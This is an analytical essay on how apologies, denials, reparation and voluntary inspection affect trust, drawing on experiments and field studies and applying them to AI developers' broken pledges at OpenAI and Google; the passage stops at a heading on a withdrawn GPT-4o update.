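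A developer that renews a broken pledge is usually in the deceptive partner's position, because its first pledge was an explicit promise. That promise may have been sincere, but the players couldn't see their partner's intentions either, only that the partner had said one thing and done another. If the public reacts as the players did, a second pledge may still win some trust, a third will win little, and the developer will need a longer record of good conduct than a company that had promised nothing.

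### The parts of an apology

The apology in the game admitted fault and expressed regret, and contained little else. Roy Lewicki, Beth Polin and Robert Lount compared fuller versions in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (2016). They distinguished six parts:

- an expression of regret
- an explanation of what went wrong
- an acknowledgement of responsibility
- a declaration of repentance, which includes a promise not to do it again
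- an offer of repair
- a request for forgiveness

Two experiments with 755 people used a scenario like Kim's, in which a job applicant had misfiled a tax return, and asked participants how effective different apologies would be. Apologies with more parts generally scored higher. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by offering repair, and requesting forgiveness mattered least. By this ranking, the offer to change OpenAI's exit agreements in Sam Altman's message was more useful than his statement that he felt "genuinely embarrassed".

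Participants in these experiments rated the apology itself. These ratings are less direct evidence of how people act than ratings of the person who apologised, and much less direct than seeing whether participants hand that person $6.

### Compensation and penance

Offering to repair harm demands more of an offender than expressing regret, especially if the offender carries out the offer. DiFonzo, Alongi and Wiele (2020), in *Apology, Restitution, and Forgiveness After Psychological Contract Breach*, compared apologies and restitution in three experiments about a broken promise of financial aid. Participants read about the breach and reported how likely they were to forgive the organisation, before and after reading its response. An apology and restitution each increased that likelihood, but restitution alone increased it more than an apology alone. An apology with restitution was also more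 effective than an apology alone.

They also found that people forgave an organisation without restitution if something else replaced their anger with warmer feelings towards it, and blaming a third party was enough to do this. A developer that blamed a contractor or a reckless rival might therefore be forgiven without repairing anything, which is a reason to be wary of using forgiveness as a guide.

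In *Understanding the effects of substantive responses on trust following a transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) studied two responses that go beyond words. Penance means accepting a punishment or paying for the harm. Regulation means accepting rules or supervision meant to prevent a repeat. Both could restore trust, to the extent that observers took them as a sign of repentance. In a conference paper of the same title, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2005) had found that apologies also worked by making observers believe the offender was repentant. Observers also found signs of repentance more informative after a competence failure than after an integrity failure.

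So the participants valued supervision largely as evidence of the offender's remorse. This makes sense if the supervision is weak or temporary. Strong supervision can prevent a second lapse by a company that isn't sorry, so an outsider predicting the company's conduct should give weight to the supervision even if the company plainly resents it.

### Volunteering for inspection

Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, found that audiences distinguish, perhaps too sharply, between inspections a company volunteers for and inspections it has to accept.

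In their first experiment, 198 students read a real newspaper report about a well-known Japanese maker of musical instruments, which had recalled electric pianos that might give users a shock. Each student then read one of two endings. In one, the company volunteered to let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory on demand and publish the findings. It also promised to close the factory if the committee caught management in any deception. In the other, the company accepted the same terms after the government and consumer groups demanded them. In both endings, the committee inspected the factory repeatedly, found nothing wrong and disbanded.

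On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the company's motives, such as its honesty and its concern for consumers, at 3.81 when it had volunteered and 2.77 when it had given in to demands. They also thought the company was more competent (3.54 against 2.94) and less likely to have another incident when it had volunteered. Students who had liked the company beforehand reacted most strongly to whether it had volunteered.

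The first experiment had no group that read about the recall alone, so it couldn't show whether volunteering for inspection had raised trust or accepting imposed inspection had lowered it. A second experiment, with 313 students, added such a group. The company was a fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand during the 2004 bird flu outbreak. Volunteering raised ratings of the company's motives by about one standard deviation compared with no inspection. Imposed inspection made no clear difference. In a third experiment, Nakayachi and Watabe found that volunteering also changed how people behaved when their own interests were at stake.

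The students who read about imposed inspections knew that outsiders had checked the company repeatedly and found no problems, yet they trusted its motives no more than students who knew of no inspection. Their reaction is partly defensible, because the committee had disbanded and the company was free to relapse, so its character mattered again. Nakayachi and Watabe ended the inspections in the story for this reason, so that they could isolate what students inferred from a company volunteering for them. But repeated clean inspections are still evidence about how a factory works, regardless of who asked for them.

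Giving outsiders permanent powers may increase trust more. Nakayachi and Watabe cite a 1993 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked people how various events would affect their trust in a nuclear power plant. The only event with a substantial positive effect was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

### The clash over denial

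Kim's first experiment suggests that a company accused of deliberate wrongdoing does better to deny it. Researchers have since disagreed about how far this finding applies to organisations.

In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017), Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis gave 282 students at Lund University in Sweden news reports about an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials on company instructions. In the weak-evidence version, investigations were continuing and the officials denied taking any money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an official accepting a bribe. The company then either confessed and apologised or called the allegations "groundless".

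The researchers expected an apology to work better than a denial against the footage, but it didn't. With strong evidence, students rated the company's integrity at 3.16 out of 7 after a denial and 2.43 after an apology. With weak evidence, the ratings were 3.59 and 2.44. Students were clearly more willing to rely on the company after a denial than after an apology when the evidence was weak, but when it was strong, denial's advantage was small and possibly due to chance.

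Henderson, Welsh and O'Leary-Kelly (2019), in *“Oops, I Did It” or “It Wasn’t Me”*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about workplaces. They studied breaches of the psychological contract, the obligations employees believe their employer has taken on. In two experiments with 918 students and working adults, they compared full reparation, partial reparation, apology, excuse, apology with an excuse, and denial that any breach had occurred. Every response except denial raised trust and eased negative feelings. Full reparation worked best, and the size of the breach made no significant difference.

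The audience's prior knowledge probably explains much of the conflict. An employee who was promised a bonus and didn't get it can see that the employer broke its word, so an apology reveals nothing new and a denial is absurd. But newspaper readers don't know whether a company paid bribes. The Swedish students rated the strong evidence at 4.84 out of 7 on average, and Fuoli and colleagues say that ratings of about 6 or more would have shown that the students found it conclusive. Many of the students therefore had no proof that the company had paid bribes until it apologized.

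In Kim's second experiment, proof that the applicant had misfiled on purpose removed the advantage of denial but didn't make her integrity rating lower after a denial than after an apology, so certainty about guilt can't be the full explanation.

The kind of lapse also differed. Bribery is deliberate almost by definition, whereas an employer may break a promise because it ran out of money or its managers misunderstood what they had offered. Fuoli and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments favouring corporate apologies used accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products. Such accidents are closer to failures of competence, and Kim also found apologies more effective after those.

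The two studies also gave their companies different options. An employer can restore trust by giving employees the specific thing they are owed. The Swedish students had lost nothing, and the energy company offered no reparation in either version. The Swedish experiment did not include a company that stayed silent or a rating from before the scandal, so it can show that denial left the company better off than apology did, but not whether denial repaired any trust or apology destroyed any. Every average rating of integrity was below the midpoint of the scale.

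Fuoli and colleagues speculate that culture also contributed. Swedes have unusually high confidence in their courts, so the students may have assumed that a guilty company wouldn't risk a flat denial. The small minority of foreign students at Lund reacted much as the Swedes did, though studying in Sweden may have shaped their views.

AI developers' lapses resemble both kinds of case. Anyone could see in early April 2025 that Google hadn't published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, much as an employee can see that a bonus hasn't arrived. Only insiders could see how many chips OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, so that lapse is more like the alleged bribes. If the two sets of results differ because of what people knew, flat denials should persuade the public mainly about lapses it can't observe, and those denials are also the hardest to check.

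Google's denial is easier to check because a reader can compare it with the wording of the commitment. The Swedish students had no similar way to check the word "groundless".

### Restored trust and deserved trust

All these experiments measure whether a response restores trust. They can't show whether the offender deserved that trust, because the experimenters either decided in advance how the offender would behave or included no later behavior.

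Every partner in the money game followed the same script whatever message the player had received, so a promise gave no information about what the partner would do. Yet one promise raised trust by 35 points just before the partner cheated, and another raised it by 58 points just before the partner turned honest. Promises may still be informative in real life, where honest people may make them more often, but the game wasn't designed to test that.

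A response that works well on audiences may deserve less weight for that reason. Companies choose their words partly for effect, and their advisers can read the same research. If denial helps after an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, guilty and innocent companies both have a reason to deny, so a denial does little to distinguish them. Fuoli and colleagues warned that companies might use such findings to manipulate the public, and stressed that they weren't offering guidelines.

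Discounting a persuasive response means leaving the estimate of the company roughly where it was. It doesn't mean treating the response as a sign of guilt, since an innocent company has at least as good a reason to deny an accusation, and a sincere one has every reason to promise improvement. The discount also doesn't apply equally to every persuasive response. Full reparation impressed participants in the workplace experiments, but it also gives the injured party what the company owed, which is valuable even if the company's motives were poor.

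Voluntary inspection is harder to judge. Nakayachi and Watabe advise companies to offer monitoring and penalties before anyone demands them, because the same inspections earn more trust when they are volunteered. A company that does this the week before a regulator acts will look better than one that waits, although the two may have the same intentions. Outsiders should therefore ask whether the company would soon have been forced to accept inspections anyway.

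## Field evidence on companies that apologise or promise reform

Researchers have tested apologies on customers who could take their money elsewhere, and a few have followed companies for years to see whether they carried out the reforms they promised. The customer studies are better controlled, but the company studies are more relevant to whether to believe an AI developer.

### What apologies do to customers

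In 2017 Uber tested apologies on 1.5 million riders in six of its largest American markets. Riders entered the experiment after a trip that ranked among the latest 5% in their city, which usually meant arriving at least 10 to 15 minutes after Uber's estimate. An hour later Uber emailed some of them a $5 coupon, an apology or both, while a comparison group received nothing. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tracked the riders' spending, net of discounts, over the next 12 weeks.

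Uber emailed three versions of the apology. In the basic version, it expressed regret that the trip had taken longer than estimated. The second added "that's our fault", and in the third Uber promised that it was working hard on arrival times "that you can count on". The table shows the estimated change in spending compared with riders who received no email.

| Email | First week | All 12 weeks |
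|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Apology accepting fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Apology promising improvement | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon without an apology | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Apology accepting fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Apology promising improvement and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Many of these differences could individually be due to chance. But when the researchers combined the three apologies without a coupon, riders who received one were spending significantly less by the end of the 12 weeks than riders who had heard nothing. The coupon helped, and adding an apology to it made little difference. Uber's own analysis suggested that a very late trip cut a rider's later spending by 5–10%, and even the coupon seems to have recovered only a small part of that loss. Only about 30% of riders opened the emails, so the effect on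 those who read them may have been larger.

Some riders had a second or third late trip, and Uber apologised again to a random half of them each time. The first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2% in the following week. The second had no clear effect. Riders who received a third apology and coupon spent less than riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think that riders treated each apology as a promise of better service and resented the broken promise more than the late trip. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because they tested repeated apologies only in the group whose emails promised improvement.

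Three of the four researchers had worked for Uber, though their contract gave nobody the right to review the paper before its release. They cite an independent experiment at Via, another ride-sharing company, in which a coupon after a bad trip raised spending but an apology alone had no significant effect.

Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009), in *The Power of Apology*, found nearly the opposite with a large seller on the German eBay site. Between November 2007 and April 2008, 632 of its customers left a neutral or negative rating. The seller asked each of them to withdraw it and, at random, offered an apology, €2.50 or €5. Of those who received an apology, 44.8% withdrew the rating, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5. The average purchase cost about €23, so €5 was a substantial refund.

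Halperin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict. A customer gives up almost nothing by withdrawing a rating, but has to pay for another Uber trip. The eBay seller also offered money in exchange for the withdrawal, which may have looked like a bribe, while Uber's coupon was a gift. The eBay apology also explained what had gone wrong (in the example that Abeler and colleagues print, the manufacturer had delivered the wrong goods), whereas the offers of money did not. Every customer received either an apology or an offer, with no plain request for comparison, so we can't tell whether the apology won people over or the money put them off.

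An apology therefore seems to work best when the audience gives up little by accepting it. A critic who softens a social media post after a developer apologises is like the eBay customer. A hospital deciding whether to keep relying on the developer's model is closer to the Uber rider, and its decision is better evidence of whether the apology restored trust.

In other respects, both settings are very different from AI safety. A late trip is common, obvious to the rider and minor. When a developer skips a safety test, its customers may never notice, and most of the risk may fall on people who don't use the product. Customers' loyalty is then a poor measure of whether the developer has repaired anything. Because Uber assigned the emails at random, its experiment, like the laboratory ones, couldn't show whether apologies predict better service.

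### An industry that promised to reform

The American chemical industry is a better test of whether promises predict conduct. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that the public hardly distinguished one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents and worker safety. Every member had to join.

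The programme specified what kinds of work companies should do, but each company set its own targets. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, with no outside check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so by the late 1990s.

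King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members, using the reports that American factories must file on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

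Members were dirtier than comparable companies from the start, and they improved more slowly. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their toxic releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about two. Compared with similar facilities, members fell behind each year by about 6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the companies' scores varied).

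That second result is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record. That comparison is a weak test, though, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier, and the data don't cover worker safety or emergency planning. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members down, but more confident that it didn't speed them up.

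The conclusion depends on the comparison group. Toxicity-weighted releases across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could have truthfully reported large cuts since joining. An outsider who looked only at members would have credited the programme with those cuts.

King and Lenox suggest that poor performers joined partly to avoid scrutiny. Membership made companies look alike from outside, and a company in trouble could point to it as proof of good intentions. In signalling terms, joining was no harder for a careless company than for a careful one, and probably easier, since nobody checked whether members did the work.

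King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to police themselves. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It was backed by a government regulator and twice gave that regulator its assessment of a member. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care now requires third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, so King and Lenox's results describe an earlier, weaker version of the programme.

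Early Responsible Care looks most like AI developers' voluntary commitments of all the settings in the field research. One company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, and the Seoul commitments also let each company set its own limits. This similarity should lower an outsider's confidence in a renewed pledge when nobody checks performance.

Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI developers today. They had more than 1,000 non-members for comparison, whereas most leading AI developers signed the Seoul commitments, leaving few to compare them with. They also had ten years of compulsory reports on a harm that factories produce every day. An AI developer can go for years without a serious accident whether or not it is careful, so a clean record over a short period is weak evidence that it is careful.

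### Companies that report themselves

A company can also respond to a lapse by reporting it before anyone else does. The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages this through its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, correct them and commit to policing themselves.

The results for companies that report themselves are more encouraging than those from Responsible Care. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that these companies later complied better with regulations and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had responded to the reports by shifting enforcement away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the shift was justified.

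Fewer inspections could improve a compliance record, because inspectors can't record violations they don't look for. The improvement in environmental performance is harder to explain that way, so the two improvements together are more convincing than the compliance record alone.

The improvement may not extend to the companies that outsiders worry about most. In their 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found it among facilities with clean records, but found no evidence of it among facilities with a history of problems. Those facilities may have improved too, but without evidence that they did, the average result adds little to the credibility of an AI developer with several past lapses.

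Pressure from regulators affected both whether companies confessed and how they behaved afterwards. An early version of the research from 2007 found that companies confessed mostly when they had reason to fear discovery, for example after an inspection, though other research on the policy found no such link with inspections. Short also studied hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports that companies that commit to policing themselves do comply better under certain conditions, and that watching them is more effective than warning them.

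A likely reason is that a company can promise reform to end a threat, then lose interest once it has passed. Regular inspections continue after the promise, so neglecting it remains risky. If the same holds for AI, a pledge a developer makes during a scandal deserves more weight when an outside body will still be examining the company a year later.

Companies may also be selective about what they confess. *Big field, small potatoes* compared violations disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the agency's ordinary enforcement uncovered. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. A company can gain a reputation for candour by confessing to small faults, but this doesn't show that it would confess to a large one.

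The setting resembles AI development in one important way, since a company usually knows about its violations before outsiders do. The main difference is that few AI developers have faced anything like routine factory inspection. A factory manager who hides a leak risks having an official with legal powers find it, but an AI developer that volunteers a serious lapse has less reason to fear discovery. Its confession may therefore be better evidence of good intentions than a factory's. For the same reason, the good behaviour that followed confessions in the factories may not follow in AI.

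### Announcements that companies never carried out

Companies in Responsible Care promised broad improvements, which made it hard to tell when one had broken its word. Share buybacks are easier to measure. In a buyback plan, a company's board authorises it to buy a stated number of its own shares. Investors usually welcome the announcement because it suggests managers are confident and will return spare cash to shareholders. But the plan sets no date for the purchases and doesn't oblige the company to make them.

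Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991 to see which carried out their plans to buy back shares. Companies with a plan in force bought an average of 9% of the available shares in a year. By the researchers' measure, earlier plans had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

A company may leave a share buyback unfinished because it needs the cash for a lawsuit or a price war, and Westphal and Zajac accept that this sometimes happens. David Ikenberry, a finance professor at the University of Illinois, found that some companies announce buybacks they never intend to pursue, but he called these phantom plans rare in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009). His findings are compatible with theirs, because a company can buy only half the shares it announced without having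 lied.

Westphal and Zajac compared companies that had announced share buybacks to find out what predicted follow-through. One predictor was how fully a company had kept an earlier, different kind of promise. Many companies had adopted plans to tie their executives' pay to shareholders' interests, but 54% of those plans never led to any grant of shares. A company that had carried out none of its pay plan later bought back about one percentage point less of the available shares each year than a company that had carried it out in full, a modest difference compared with the average of 9%. A record of unfinished buybacks had a similar but less certain effect.

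A company's past conduct mattered more where the chief executive dominated the board, for example by having appointed most of its members. When the chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average, the effect of a neglected pay plan roughly doubled, to about two percentage points. Companies also bought back less stock when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left buybacks unfinished. Westphal and Zajac think executives learned from their own and others' experience that announcing a buyback could satisfy investors even if the company bought no shares.

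Investors don't seem to have learned to discount promises that companies often fail to carry out. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied pay plans at more than 400 companies over ten years. A company's share price could rise when it adopted a plan, even if the plan was never used. Adopting a plan also made the company less likely to make other reforms that would have weakened the chief executive. In later work on share buybacks, they found no sign that investors discounted new announcements as evidence grew that companies hadn't completed earlier ones. These investors had money at stake and could look up how many shares a company had bought. If they were slow to check, a favourable public reaction to an AI developer's new safety plan is poor evidence that the developer will carry it out.

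Like a buyback plan, OpenAI's computing pledge stated a total but no schedule. It was harder to check than a buyback because OpenAI published no running count of the chips it had supplied. The harm from a broken promise also differs. A company may sensibly drop a buyback, and its shareholders lose little if it does, but dropping a safety measure can leave other people exposed to a danger they were told the company would control. The buyback results are therefore more useful for showing that a company's record and the independence of its board matter than for estimating how often developers break their word.

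### The legal price of saying sorry

Researchers could compare what the chemical companies and the firms that announced buybacks said with what they did. Sometimes a company says nothing after a lapse, and fear of a lawsuit is one possible reason. Evidence on how much that fear matters comes from American medicine.

Most American states have passed apology laws, which bar patients from using at least some of a doctor's expressions of regret as evidence in a malpractice suit. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more freely and that patients would then be less likely to sue. Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does sorry work?*, compared changes in states that passed such laws with changes over the same period in states that hadn't, and found that the laws helped resolve cases sooner. The reductions in payments and settlement time were greatest for the most severe injuries.

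McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*. They obtained eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the physicians in one specialty. Among physicians who didn't regularly perform surgery, apology laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment, but they made no substantial difference to either among surgeons.

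The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different data. Ho and Liu used a public database of malpractice payments, which leaves out claims that ended without a payment. The insurer's records included those claims, so McMichael and colleagues could see whether the laws changed the number of lawsuits as well as their cost. Their evidence is stronger on whether an apology law reduces a doctor's overall legal risk, although it comes from a single specialty. Both teams studied what happened after a state changed its law and did not observe the apologies themselves.

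An apology can also reveal a mistake to a patient who had blamed the illness for a bad recovery. The law can keep the doctor's words out of court, but the patient can still use them to look for other evidence. This would explain why the laws did more harm to physicians who don't operate, if their mistakes are harder for patients to notice.

Silence after a hidden lapse is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions. Lawyers may advise sincere and insincere AI developers alike to stay silent, and that advice is most persuasive when an admission would reveal a fault that nobody outside the company had noticed. But silence also gives outsiders no reason to trust the company, since they still do not know whether anything went wrong.

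Legal risk is a weaker excuse when the lapse is already public, as Google's missing safety report was, or when nobody has suffered an injury that a court could compensate, as with most late reports and missed deadlines. But if an accident damages another company, a sincere developer may have good reason to choose its words with a lawyer.

Even then, fear of a lawsuit explains a missing admission better than complete silence. The German eBay seller worded its apology to avoid admitting guilt, and the apology still worked better than the offers of money. A developer can usually confirm what happened, or say when it will publish a report, without admitting negligence. It can also repair the fault while saying very little. Outsiders should therefore give a missing apology less weight when the legal risk is real, but they have no similar reason to excuse a missing repair.

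## Apologies and reversals at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

No AI developer has a ten-year record like the ones researchers had for chemical companies, but a few corrections are old enough to follow from the original promise to the aftermath. Three of the five cases here are OpenAI's, and the others come from Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

From 2019, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to cancel departing employees' vested shares, the ones they had already earned, unless they signed a release. Those who signed agreed never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to decide. OpenAI had never publicly promised that former employees could criticise it, but it paid its employees largely in shares, and people who work at start-ups generally assume that their vested shares belong to them.

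Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, exposed the terms on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised the next day. He said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the message alongside Piper's reports. Altman admitted carelessness but denied anything worse, which is roughly the approach Kim's experiments would have supported.

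Four days later Piper published company documents that made the denial harder to believe. Altman had signed the April 2023 papers that set up the holding company for employees' shares and gave OpenAI sweeping powers to take the shares back. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that he probably did know. His signature proves that he had the chance to know, but it's weaker evidence that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. Still, only his own word supports the claim in his apology that he didn't know. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI knew about the clause before Vox reported it and hadn't told the people it affected.

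OpenAI went further than Altman's apology. He had invited worried former employees to contact him, but on 23 May OpenAI wrote to them itself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It promised not to cancel any vested shares and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were people whose agreements were "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

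Only the recipients could confirm any of this. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published about a week later, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom five had publicly reported their release. One former employee, who had asked for and received OpenAI's permission to speak, explained in reply that the email lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so announcing the release might itself have been a breach. The low count therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had left out the rest.

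The emails also differed. OpenAI told some former employees that it was "releasing" them from the clause and others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. Another former employee, who had moved to METR, pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal status of an email unclear.

OpenAI also kept some power over former employees' shares, because the company is private and they can usually sell only at sales it arranges. When one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead said it could exclude him from those sales. Five senators asked about such exclusions in a U.S. Senate letter in July 2024, but OpenAI answered a different question, saying it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares. NDTV reported that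 OpenAI did pledge not to enforce the ban on criticism except in specific cases. Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August about a related complaint that OpenAI's confidentiality terms illegally stopped staff from raising safety risks.

In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal court to hear their criticisms of OpenAI's plan to restructure. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit terms. Markov had joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for caution. But he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if the lawsuit succeeded.

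The court filing is also some of the best evidence that the correction worked. In it, twelve people publicly criticised OpenAI, and at least one of them still held shares. There has been no public report since then of OpenAI cancelling anyone's shares.

Other limits on what staff can disclose remain. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) names them. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for speaking up, which the company disputes. The firings show that safety researchers can still lose their jobs by talking to outsiders, but they don't show that the old fault has returned, because a ban on leaking secrets is different from a ban on criticism.

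Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In early July 2024, one of its co-founders wrote that the company had never tied such clauses to vested shares but had routinely put them in severance agreements. He said that it had been removing them since 1 June and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so and to raise safety concerns, though the company would still honour mutual agreements.

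Anthropic began correcting its policy two weeks after the Vox report on OpenAI, when any AI company with similar clauses had good reason to check its own agreements. An Anthropic co-founder regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A critic replied that at least one employee's agreement had clearly forbidden it. Anthropic, too, had reversed a policy while describing its past in terms that people with inside knowledge disputed.

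### OpenAI's computing pledge

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after the computing pledge, having never given it close to a fifth of its chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, made the shortage public when he resigned, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for chips. Four days later Kahn published the fuller account from people familiar with the team. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its managers refused requests from the team, including some for extra chips between budgets. Five of these sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence. A sixth said the problem had existed from the start. The disagreement matters for judging motive, because a shortage from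 the start would suggest that OpenAI never planned to deliver at the rate people expected.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by thanking Leike and describing a safety strategy built on testing models in development. OpenAI's first detailed answer about the pledge seems to have come more than two months later, when the senators asked whether the company would keep it. Altman posted a version the following day, which NDTV quoted, and the wording changed each time.

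| Statement | Share | Of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Computing power secured by that date | Controlling superintelligence | Four years |
| Letter to senators, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% | Computing power OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None |

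OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the pledge to cover work across the company. This is partly right, because the original announcement involved many teams, but only in work on superintelligence. Under the new wording, OpenAI could also count ordinary product safety work that it would have had to do anyway, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions.

The change in the third column of the table may matter more. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units three years later. On the simplest reading, the original pledge required 20 units, or 2% of the later total. Altman's post sounds like a promise of 200 units. A reader who saw only the post would think the commitment grew with OpenAI's computing power, when the original pledge becomes a smaller share of the total every year.

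Nobody outside OpenAI could check either version. The best later evidence is still the New Yorker's figure of 1–2% for the team's share. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the investigation behind that figure in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. A summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that the team often had to use the oldest hardware.

A share of OpenAI's growing computing power isn't directly comparable with a share of its July 2023 stock. But 2% of the total would equal 20% of that stock only if OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold in the ten months before the team closed. The four years end in July 2027, and until then OpenAI can say, as it told the senators, that it continues to uphold the commitment. It could settle the question by publishing a figure and letting an auditor see the records behind it.

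### Google's late safety report

Before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, Google had promised three times to publish what it learned about the safety of its models. Besides making the White House and Seoul commitments, it had agreed in October 2023 to follow a voluntary G7 code that also calls for public reports.

The spokesperson who called the missing report "forthcoming" also told Nolan and Kahn, who exposed the gap, that Google had finished its internal safety evaluations before the release. Google presumably meant this as reassurance, but if it's true, the company had results and chose not to publish them yet, which is the less innocent of the two explanations Bankston had suggested.

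The six-page card that followed in April contained no substantive detail about outside testing. Google had given the British government's AI institute earlier versions of Gemini to test, but that month it didn't answer when reporters asked whether the institute had tested this version. In an August letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, the 60 lawmakers asked Google to name every outside tester, give the dates of the tests, and commit to a fixed timetable for reports on future models.

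Nolan reported that Google said only then that the institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. Google took nearly five months to disclose this, though one line in the original model card would have been enough. Its statement did not name the other testers or give dates, so readers could confirm that a report now existed but not how thoroughly anyone outside Google had examined the model.

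Google documented its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, more promptly, publishing the model card on launch day in November 2025. It also released a model card with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

It is less clear whether Google followed its safety framework in the week before it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 12 February it upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a campaign group, asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it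 had run additional evaluations and that they confirmed the upgrade was safe.

Gallagher suspects that the upgrade was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean that the public used an undocumented frontier model for seven days. The timing supports this suspicion but does not prove it, because Deep Think spends more computation on each question, and that alone can raise a score a great deal. Whichever model it was, Google implied in its second answer that it had again run safety tests without publishing the results at launch. The gap this time was one week instead of three, and the lapse, if it was one, concerned an upgrade and not a flagship. Google had become quicker to publish its main documents but had not settled the question the lawmakers had pressed, which was exactly when a report is due.

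### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

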